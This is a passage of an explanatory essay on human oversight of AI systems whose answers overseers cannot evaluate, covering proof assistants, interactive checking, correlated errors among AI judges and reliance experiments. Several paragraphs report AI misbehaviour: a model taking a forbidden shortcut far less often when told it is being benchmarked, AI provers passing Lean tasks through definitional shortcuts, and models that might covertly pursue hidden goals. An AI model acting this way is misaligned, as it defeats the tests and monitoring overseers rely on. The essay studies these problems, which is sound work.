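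When the record favours neither side, strategy-graded reliance gives no reason to prefer one forecast to the other. Averaging them may well beat both.

Even in forecasting, past success is good evidence only when the new question resembles the old ones. Success on questions that resolve within a few months is weak evidence about a forecast for 2050, and that forecast will be scored too late to help anyone who has to act on it now.

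Records are least trustworthy when an AI behaves differently because it suspects a test. In a quick, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Overseers could try to watch the AI at work instead, but the UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

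## What it means to be unable to evaluate a task

A track record is useful only if somebody was able to tell which answers were right. When an overseer can't tell, it may be for any of four reasons, which people often run together:

- She could not have produced the answer, although she can check it easily. In July 2026 an AI helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Mathematicians had looked for one for decades, but they confirmed this one within a day.
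- She can check the answer only with help or at great cost. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 is 17 million lines long, and nobody is going to read it all.
- She cannot check the answer at all, although there is a correct one. A highly capable AI either is or isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own, but no existing test can settle which.
- People don't agree on what would make an answer correct. Physicists, for instance, differ over which problems are interesting enough to work on.

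The reason an overseer cannot evaluate a task depends on the overseer as well as the task. A physicist could check the answer about the colliding carts in seconds, while a participant who knew no physics might have needed an afternoon with a textbook.

### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check whether its answers are correct. Suppose an AI says there is a route through a maze. A person can trust that answer or solve the maze herself. But if the AI also draws the route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. She then accepts the routes that work and spends her time on the other mazes, so she and the AI can do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is often wrong.

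They compare this to NP problems in computer science. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, such as a completed Sudoku grid, that a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the certificate may take vastly longer. (Mazes are actually easy for computers, but for people the gap between searching and checking is similar.)

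Drawing a route through a maze allows only one-sided verification. It can show that the maze has a way through, but not that it has none, because if the AI's route crosses a wall, another route may still work. If a flat maze has no way through, an unbroken wall separates the entrance from the exit, and the AI could support the answer "no" by highlighting that wall. So whether people can check an answer depends partly on what the AI shows them.

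Now suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. A route to the AI's chosen exit is little help, because the person still has to search for shorter routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would solve this. But that assumes she can trust each route to be the shortest. A route with a needless detour still looks valid because it crosses no walls, so she could easily pick the wrong exit.

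Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from experiments with AI explanations. The explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone in only five, on tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, where people could use the explanation to check the answer. This fits the theory well, although Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed checking.

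A later experiment supports them more directly. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and say whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without AI help. The highlights reduced over-reliance on the easy biographies but not on the hard ones, and may have increased it on the hardest.

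In an earlier study, explanations did reduce over-reliance when the mazes were harder. A complicated maze takes more effort to solve, but a drawn route is still either valid or not. A biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon remains ambiguous however carefully someone reads the highlighted words.

### Convincing people who could not find the answer

Psychologists had studied a similar problem in groups of people. If one member has the right answer, when can that person convince the rest? As Fok and Weld recount, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) called a solution demonstrable if four conditions hold:

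- The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as algebra.
- There is enough information to reach a solution within that system.
- The members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
- The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

On maths puzzles that met these conditions, a group needed only one member with the right answer.

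The list also helps diagnose what goes wrong when the member with the answer is an AI. Physicists arguing over which problem is more interesting have no agreed system. A judge predicting whether a defendant will reoffend lacks information because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Participants who had never heard of conservation of momentum couldn't recognise a good explanation of the carts. And if developers trained an AI to sound convincing, its explanation may not demonstrate that its answer is right, even when it is.

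Fok and Weld group predicting reoffending with aesthetic judgement, as tasks that may have no demonstrable answer. This hides an important difference, because if a judge releases a defendant, we may later learn whether the prediction was right, whereas we cannot learn which of two paintings is better by waiting.

### A counterexample that took a day to confirm

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can always be undone, so no two points end up in the same place.

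The 2026 counterexample is a map on three numbers, x, y and z. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place. Part of the check takes one line of arithmetic. The map's third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) and is also 0 at (0, 0, −1/4). The other two outputs agree as well. The remaining step, working out the determinant, is tedious but routine.

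The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification" and explains why finding the map was so hard. For polynomials of this size, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant all have to cancel out, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Brute force was therefore very unlikely to succeed. (The post gives the number of cancellations as 1,299, but the formula next to it comes to 1,329. The slip doesn't affect the argument.)

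In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with a proof assistant, a program that tests every step of a proof. Their entry is dated 20 July, the same day as the announcement.

This was an unusually favourable case, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. If the conjecture had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof to establish it.

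### Proofs that a computer checks

Proof assistants can also check proofs that are far too long to read. In Lean, the most prominent proof assistant in recent AI mathematics, the author writes the proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleep. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

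The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computers could establish that the code compiled, that it proved a particular formal statement, and that several independent checkers accepted it. But experts in Lean and number theory had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis.

A proof assistant's kernel can't check whether a formal statement says what its author meant, because it has no access to that meaning. In an example from *Lean Atlas* (2026), someone wants to state that 3/2 = 1.5 but forgets to specify what kind of numbers these are. Lean treats them as whole numbers, drops the remainder, and reads the statement as 3/2 = 1. That statement is true, so Lean will accept a proof of it.

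A theorem's assumptions can be faulty too. If they contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and a proof of the theorem is worthless. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports cases of this from an audit of five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. The audit software raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a computer could confirm the fault. These counts include multiple versions of the same problems, so they aren't error rates. AI provers may also exploit such faults. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition.

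Even so, the part people have to check is usually much smaller than the proof. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of nearly two million lines. Its authors took responsibility for the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but did not try to check the proof line by line. People had even less to check for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement came from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted. If an AI invented new concepts and proved theorems about them, people would have a lot more to read and might struggle to say what the theorems meant.

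### Checking an answer by questioning the AI

Most claims have no formal proof, but an overseer can ask the AI for details and check some of them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when such checks justify accepting a claim. They adapt the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited resources questions an immensely powerful prover that may be dishonest.

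In the main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as Lee not being due at a keynote and a panel at the same time. In each round she picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the records. If a check fails, she rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and she accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold she chose beforehand.

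The guarantee depends on limits to two error rates in each round:

- The false-pass rate, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random check misses it 99% of the time, so q = 0.99.
- The human error rate, 1 − c, is the highest chance that she carries out the check incorrectly, so c is how reliable she is at worst.

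To be sure of catching a false claim, she must pick a check that exposes it and carry out that check correctly. A false claim therefore has at most a 1 − c(1 − q) chance of passing a round.

We call this number p. The evidence starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/p, and a failed check drops it to zero. If the claim is false, each check passes with a probability of at most p, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. The organiser is like a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If she waits until the evidence reaches 20 before accepting a claim, she will accept a false one at most 5% of the time, whatever the AI tells her.

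True claims have a weaker guarantee. In every round, the AI must supply adequate details, with probability at least a, and the organiser must check them correctly, with probability c. If these rates stay the same and there are enough rounds to reach the threshold, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim after K rounds is only (a × c)^K. Extra checks make false claims less likely to be accepted, but they also create more chances to reject a true one.

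The method can work well when each check is powerful. Suppose an AI multiplies two large matrices (grids of numbers). The overseer can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and see whether the results match. This takes far less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the overseer wants to accept no more than 5% of wrong products and reject no more than 10% of right ones. They assume she would redo the full multiplication correctly about 94% of the time, which could let through 6% of wrong products. Five quick checks, each about 99% reliable, cut this to 3% and still accept at least 91% of right products.

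These reliability figures are assumptions that nobody tested on people. If the full multiplication were somewhat easier than assumed, it would meet both targets too.

The schedule shows how badly the method can do when each check is weak. With 100 requirements and an organiser who is 90% reliable, reaching the 5% target takes more than 300 passed checks. She would do better to go through the entire list twice, which takes 200 checks and, if her mistakes are independent, misses a given conflict only 1% of the time (author's own calculation).

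Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one AI model questioned another, without using their threshold rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the questioner accepted 67% of the other model's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only answers that the other model never changed. On questions from the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair's figures were 25% and 32%. The questioner may simply have known too little to ask about the points that mattered. Conversation alone is no substitute for checks with a known chance of exposing an error. (Other methods have AI systems debate or criticise each other's answers to help the overseer.)

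### Fuzzy tasks

The organiser can write her list because any conflict must break at least one requirement on it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a list. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. Some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can see whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know.

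Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A bigger panel of reviewers would help if their mistakes were random, but if they all share a blind spot, adding reviewers will only make the wrong answer look better supported.

Their main example is estimating the probability that a new AI model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Developers can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internal activity, and judge what it implies about situations they haven't tested.

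Overseers also have to combine evidence from different tests. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of clearing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, all three will clear it 0.1% of the time. If they rest on the same mistaken assumption, they could all clear it 10% of the time. An overseer who assumes the tests are independent could check the code and figures in every test, find nothing wrong, and still underestimate the chance that all three clear a dangerous model by a factor of 100.

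A reasonable objection to this pessimism is that science has often coped without an answer key. Most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this kind of correction needs time and mistakes that people can survive, whereas a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovered the error. Their reply is persuasive for the most dangerous systems, but much less so for ordinary research, where a misjudged result usually does limited harm before somebody corrects it.

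The word "fuzzy" also covers two different problems. The question of whether a model is scheming has an answer, and better tools for examining models might one day reveal it. But no tool can settle which physics problem is most interesting until physicists agree on what to measure.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even when a task has a definite answer, the people who write the answer key can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems of this kind from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists from neighbouring specialties much longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

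Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Rechecking disagreements can't reveal problems on which the expert and the AI made the same mistake, so other errors may remain.

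Older physics tests had far more faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six of them and identify the causes of 308 apparent AI errors. The physicists attributed 194 to a wrong key or a badly posed question, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the AI. In one of the grading cases, a program had rejected a formula because it was written differently from the equivalent formula in the key.

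For four of the tests, the reviewers looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by the model GPT-5.6 Sol, so they would have missed any wrong answer in the key that the model also gave. They still found faults in 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

The physicists in Chandra and colleagues' study could correct their solutions because they could follow the calculations and see where they had gone wrong. Otherwise, their errors would have stayed in the key.

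## The argument that the goal becomes ill-defined

An overseer who can't follow an AI's work has no such way of finding errors. This suggests an argument that the usual goal of reliance makes no sense for her:

1. Relying appropriately on an AI means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it requires discrimination.
2. Discrimination requires evidence that varies with the AI's correctness from case to case.
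3. An overseer who cannot evaluate the task has no such evidence.
4. So nothing she can do counts as relying appropriately.

Premise 2 is close to a theorem of probability. A clue helps separate right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with one kind than with the other. If an AI writes equally fluent explanations for both, fluency doesn't help tell them apart. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) reaches a similar requirement from philosophy, drawing on Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who must be competent and also show some detectable sign by which an inquirer can judge whether to rely on them.

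The conclusion is slightly too strong as worded, because an overseer can succeed by luck. If one of ten answers is incorrect and she rejects one at random, she has a 10% chance of rejecting the incorrect one. If she does, she has relied on the AI perfectly by the outcome-graded definition. The conclusion should be that she has no reliable way to meet the goal.

### Three meanings of "ill-defined"

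Fok and Weld also complain that appropriate reliance is not well defined, but they mean that researchers use the term for different things. The argument above would apply even if everyone settled on the outcome-graded definition. It could be taken to show any of three things:

- There is no fact about whether the overseer relied appropriately.
- There is a fact, but it cannot guide her.
- There is a fact, but nobody can measure it.

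Which of these is true depends on why she can't evaluate the task.

| The overseer's problem | Is there a fact? | Can it guide her? | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She couldn't find the answer but can easily check it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She can check it only with help or at great cost | Yes | Only if she gets the help or pays the cost | Yes |
| She can't check it, although it is either right or wrong | Yes | No | Only if a test or a later event reveals the answer |
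| People disagree about what would make it right | No | No | No |

In the third row, suppose a highly capable AI assures its developers that it has no hidden goals, and they believe it. If it does have hidden goals, they have over-relied on it, even if nobody ever finds out.

The goal is literally ill-defined only in the last row. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes a possible case, in which mental-health experts rated an AI's responses after a 90-minute session meant to give them a shared understanding of the task and the scale. They still disagreed too much for their combined ratings to be a sound answer key. The paper argues that further discussion wouldn't help, because one expert would have to abandon their clinical philosophy, and because adjudication assumes that there is a correct answer to find. But disagreement alone doesn't prove that there is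 no correct answer. Radiologists also disagree about whether an X-ray shows a broken bone, and that question has a correct answer.

The argument's premises are all about evidence, so they support the second meaning, that the goal cannot guide the overseer. Ferrario and colleagues make a related point about complementarity. Researchers can calculate it only once they have the right answers, so it can't help a person who has to decide now, and if she already had the right answers she wouldn't need the AI. The same is true of outcome-graded reliance, even when the overseer is an expert. An expert doesn't have the right answers either, but she can follow the calculation, which is usually a good substitute.

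### Accepting answers at random

Suppose an overseer has no discrimination at all. She accepts a share r of the AI's answers, chosen without any clue as to which are right, and gives her own answer to the remaining questions. If the AI's accuracy is a and hers is h, her expected accuracy is

r × a + (1 − r) × h

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time, and r = 0.9, her accuracy is 0.81 + 0.06 = 87%. She would have scored 90% by accepting every answer. The table shows the results at other rates over 1,000 questions (author's own calculation).

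| Share of answers accepted | Correct final answers | Wrong AI answers she accepts | Right AI answers she sets aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 50 | 450 |
| 90% | 870 | 90 | 90 |
| 95% | 885 | 95 | 45 |
| 100% | 900 | 100 | 0 |

Accepting an AI's answers 90% of the time because it is right 90% of the time is what psychologists call probability matching. Here it produces 30 fewer correct answers than accepting every answer. At that rate, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally common mistakes, but this balance has no value in itself.

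At 95%, the wrong answers she accepts outnumber the right answers she rejects by about two to one. A researcher who counted these mistakes would say that she mainly over-relies, yet she would do better if she accepted even more answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* points to this contradiction in published experiments. Teams that score below their AI seem to under-rely on it, but researchers who look at individual decisions find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice.

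The formula is linear in r, so the best rate is at one end of the range. She should accept everything if the AI is more accurate than she is, and nothing if it is less accurate. If they are equally accurate, every rate gives the same score, so no single level of reliance is the appropriate one.

Unequal stakes can change whether it is better to accept everything or reject everything. Suppose an overseer reviews code changes written by an AI but can't tell which are correct. A correct change is worth £1,000, a faulty one costs £20,000, and turning a change down costs nothing. If 90% of the changes are correct, accepting them all loses an average of £1,100 per change, so she should reject them all even though most are correct.

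So if an overseer cannot tell the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and all mistakes are equally bad, appropriate reliance under the strategy-graded definition just means accepting every answer, and only if she has good reason to think that the AI is better than she is. Fok and Weld make much the same point about a person who cannot check an AI's claim that a maze has a way through, and can only trust it blindly or disregard it.

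She doesn't need to be certain. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI is 90% accurate and a 30% chance that it is only 40% accurate, its expected accuracy is 75%, which is higher than her own 60%. But her mistakes will no longer average out, because every decision depends on the same guess about the AI. If it is only 40% accurate, she will get about 600 of the 1,000 questions wrong, compared with 400 on her own.

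### An ideal out of reach

One objection is that the goal is well defined but unattainable. Courts, for example, aim to convict all of the guilty and none of the innocent. No court achieves this, but the aim still makes sense, and courts get closer to it by demanding better evidence.

This is a good answer to the claim that there is no fact about whether the overseer relied appropriately. It is less helpful to the overseer herself, because imitating the ideal doesn't bring her closer to it. A perfect overseer would accept exactly 900 of the 1,000 answers. If the actual overseer accepts 900 without knowing which ones to accept, she scores 870. She would do better to accept all 1,000, even though a perfect overseer wouldn't. The ideal is more useful to people who can change her evidence, such as a developer who could make the AI show its work in a form she can check.

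### Deferring without discrimination

Premise 1 is true if reliance is graded by its outcomes but false if it is graded by the strategy behind it. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI she knows is better than her at the task is following the best policy available to her, even though she can't tell which answers are right.

Philosophers have debated this policy for human experts. Preemptionism is the view that a recognised authority's verdict should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed with them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains the main argument for applying it to AI. If a system reliably outperforms you, deferring to it only partly, by mixing its verdicts with your own reasoning, risks making you less accurate. The overseer who accepts 90% of the answers at random is an extreme example of partial deference.

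Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism, partly because AI systems lack the hesitation and other signs that reveal when a human expert is out of their depth. In the alternative that Lange proposes, people defer to a reliable AI by default but withhold deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
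- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

This advice is sensible, but it still requires discrimination. Most of these situations arise in some cases and not in others, so recognising them means sorting the AI's answers. An overseer who can't recognise any of them will defer every time, as a preemptionist would.

An overseer might at least notice when an answer is absurd. *Preemptive Authority* describes the view that a layperson who meets an obviously false expert judgement should dispute it instead of deferring. That seems right for gross errors. But when physicists disagreed with several of GPT-6 Astra's answers to their own problems, the physicists turned out to be wrong. The better the AI is compared with the overseer, the weaker her impression that an answer is wrong becomes as evidence of an error.

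The objection to premise 1 therefore succeeds, but if the overseer accepts everything, her approval carries no information about any particular answer. Fok and Weld ask why people shouldn't then simply let the AI work alone, and they call it naive to think that a person who trusts blindly provides meaningful oversight. As far as accuracy is concerned, they seem to be right.

### The novice and the two experts

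Premise 3 is the easiest to attack, because people who can't evaluate a claim can often evaluate whoever is making it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice has no opinions of their own about the subject, or not enough confidence in them to use them. Much of what each expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice is in no position to know whether it is true. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice may have anyway:

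- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", including the credentials they award
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

The last three mainly show which expert is more reliable in general. That could help an overseer decide whether to accept all of an AI's answers or none, but it would do little to help them identify which of a good AI's answers are wrong.

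Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. They carry over to AI with little change. Most people alive today can't say whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Novices can then find out who was right, as they can with other forecasts.

Interests are often easy to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An overseer usually knows who built an AI and what they sell. But Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect. AI companies could share such a bias, because they have similar incentives and use similar training methods.

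The idea of meta-experts transfers poorly if the meta-experts are AI systems themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had language models mark other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

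*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) shows how this happens when researchers use one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. If the judge and the other model make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct, which inflates the scores of weaker models. If a stronger model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks that answer wrong. An AI judge is therefore least useful for assessing a model better than itself, which is when an overseer most needs help.

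That leaves arguments and agreement, which do vary from case to case. Goldman accepts that novices can seldom judge the arguments themselves. But they may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other has no answer to the rebuttals, which is some evidence of greater expertise. Goldman warns against reading much into a quick and smooth delivery, which a skilled debater can learn. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to look better than real experts who lack debating skills. This is a serious worry with language models, which can produce fluent rebuttals of almost any claim, including true ones.

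### When AI systems agree

Asking another AI is easy, so agreement between AIs is the evidence overseers are most likely to have. Goldman illustrates worthless agreement with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once the guru has made a claim, hearing it from a thousand followers adds no evidence.

The reasoning uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Write X for the first expert's endorsing the claim and Y for the second's. For both endorsements together, the ratio is

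[P(X if true) ÷ P(X if false)] × [P(Y given X, if true) ÷ P(Y given X, if false)]

The first bracket is what the novice learns from the first expert, and the second is what the second expert adds. A follower who always agrees with the guru, whether the claim is true or false, adds nothing, because the second bracket is 1. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, regardless of the truth. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that non-independent opinions are not worthless in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

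Researchers can measure how often different AI models make the same mistakes, so this question doesn't have to be settled in the abstract. The models' errors are partly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs with a known answer, the models were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56.

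If two judges had exactly these figures and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.6% of the pairs, and when they agreed they would be right more than 99% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of the pairs, and when they agree they are right about 95% of the time (author's own calculation). One judge alone would be right 92% of the time, so a second opinion helps, but much less than it would if the errors were independent.

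Other comparisons had similar results. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models on questions with four options and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't reveal which one.

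*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters' errors can correlate even when none of them made a mistake. If several good forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, their errors all go in the same direction.

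*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between independently trained models can serve as a check on their answers, and that the decisive factor is how independent their errors are. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were much more independent between strong and weak judges, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But the three judges from different companies had scored 93.3% without any weak judges, so adding judges with independent errors is of limited use when those judges are often wrong.

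An overseer can also put the same question to one AI several times. This is the closest thing to consulting the guru's followers, but it can still expose errors that the AI makes inconsistently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested how well two models' answers held up when the models answered each question three more times. This test separated right answers from wrong ones with discrimination scores of 0.77 and 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. However, repetition misses errors that a model makes every time. All three repetitions supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

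Disagreement between AI judges is in one way more informative than agreement. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out what an overseer can infer about the judges without an answer key. Suppose two AIs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 100. One of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has made 50 or more mistakes and can't be more than 95% accurate. If they agree on everything, both could be right every time or wrong every time. An overseer can use disagreement as a warning that at least one AI is making mistakes, but she can't tell from it which AI to believe.

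Levy objects more generally that the criteria on Goldman's list are good but take expertise to apply. For instance, to know whether scientists agree for good reasons, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should depend on one another, which varies by field. In practice, people use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which doesn't help someone who starts out trusting the wrong sources.

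This objection applies only partly to AI, because researchers can put thousands of test questions to language models and count their shared mistakes, which nobody can do with every climate scientist. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which errors a group of judges share. But somebody has to supply the trusted answers, so Levy's objection still applies in another form. An overseer whose questions are too hard for anyone to answer has to assume that the AIs' errors coincide about as often on those questions as on easier ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike* give some reason to doubt that assumption, since both found that errors coincide more as models become more capable.

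### The argument that survives

Premise 3 is false as worded. An overseer who knows nothing about a subject can still repeat the question or consult a second AI, and the results will say something about which answers are suspect. The premise holds only for errors that leave no such trace, because the AI makes them consistently and other AIs make them too. A narrower version of the argument avoids the objections:

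1. On some tasks, everything the overseer can observe, including indirect evidence, is as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right.
2. If she has to choose between the AI's answers and her own on those tasks, no policy can be expected to beat the better of accepting everything and accepting nothing.
3. To know which of these is better, she needs a reason to think that the AI is more accurate than she is, or less, and such reasons ultimately depend on cases in which somebody could tell right answers from wrong ones.
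4. So on those tasks, the instruction to rely on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong gives her no guidance beyond a choice between two blanket policies. If there are no sufficiently similar cases with known answers, it doesn't give her even that.

This version of the argument doesn't imply that appropriate reliance is meaningless, and it allows for an overseer who can evaluate some parts of her job better than others. She may be able to check an AI's arithmetic but not whether its assumptions are sound.

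How many tasks satisfy the first premise is an empirical question, and in practice an overseer will more often have weak evidence than none. Weak evidence may still not justify overruling the AI. For example, the trainee did best to accept the AI's answers on the "clear" X-rays, even though these included almost all of the AI's mistakes.

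## What experiments show when the AI is the stronger party

Experiments can test how well people use weak evidence about an AI's answers, as long as the experimenter knows which answers are right. When the AI is better at the task, people usually do better with its advice than alone, but worse than if they had accepted all of it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large meta-analysis of that question. It covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 effect sizes that each compared people working with an AI to people or the AI working alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are now mostly of historical interest. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate the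 leading language models and many used simple classifiers.

The experiments measured performance on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

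The paper tests separately for complementarity, which it calls synergy, and for augmentation, which means only that the person does better with the AI than alone.

| | All results | AI better alone | Person better alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Complementarity | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 249 | 121 |

(When the person is better alone, the two comparisons are really the same one. The figures of 0.40 and 0.46 differ because they come from different statistical models.)

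The AI helped people, but when it was the stronger party they would have done better to leave the task to it. When people were the stronger party, they did better with the AI than alone. Those people must have had some idea of which answers to accept, because accepting advice at random would have produced a loss in both cases.

Results also varied widely around the averages. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes were positive, so complementarity was fairly common.

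### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs, with an AI that was equally accurate on both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
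| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it. This is plausible, but their meta-analysis doesn't test it, because it has no separate measure of how well people told right advice from wrong.

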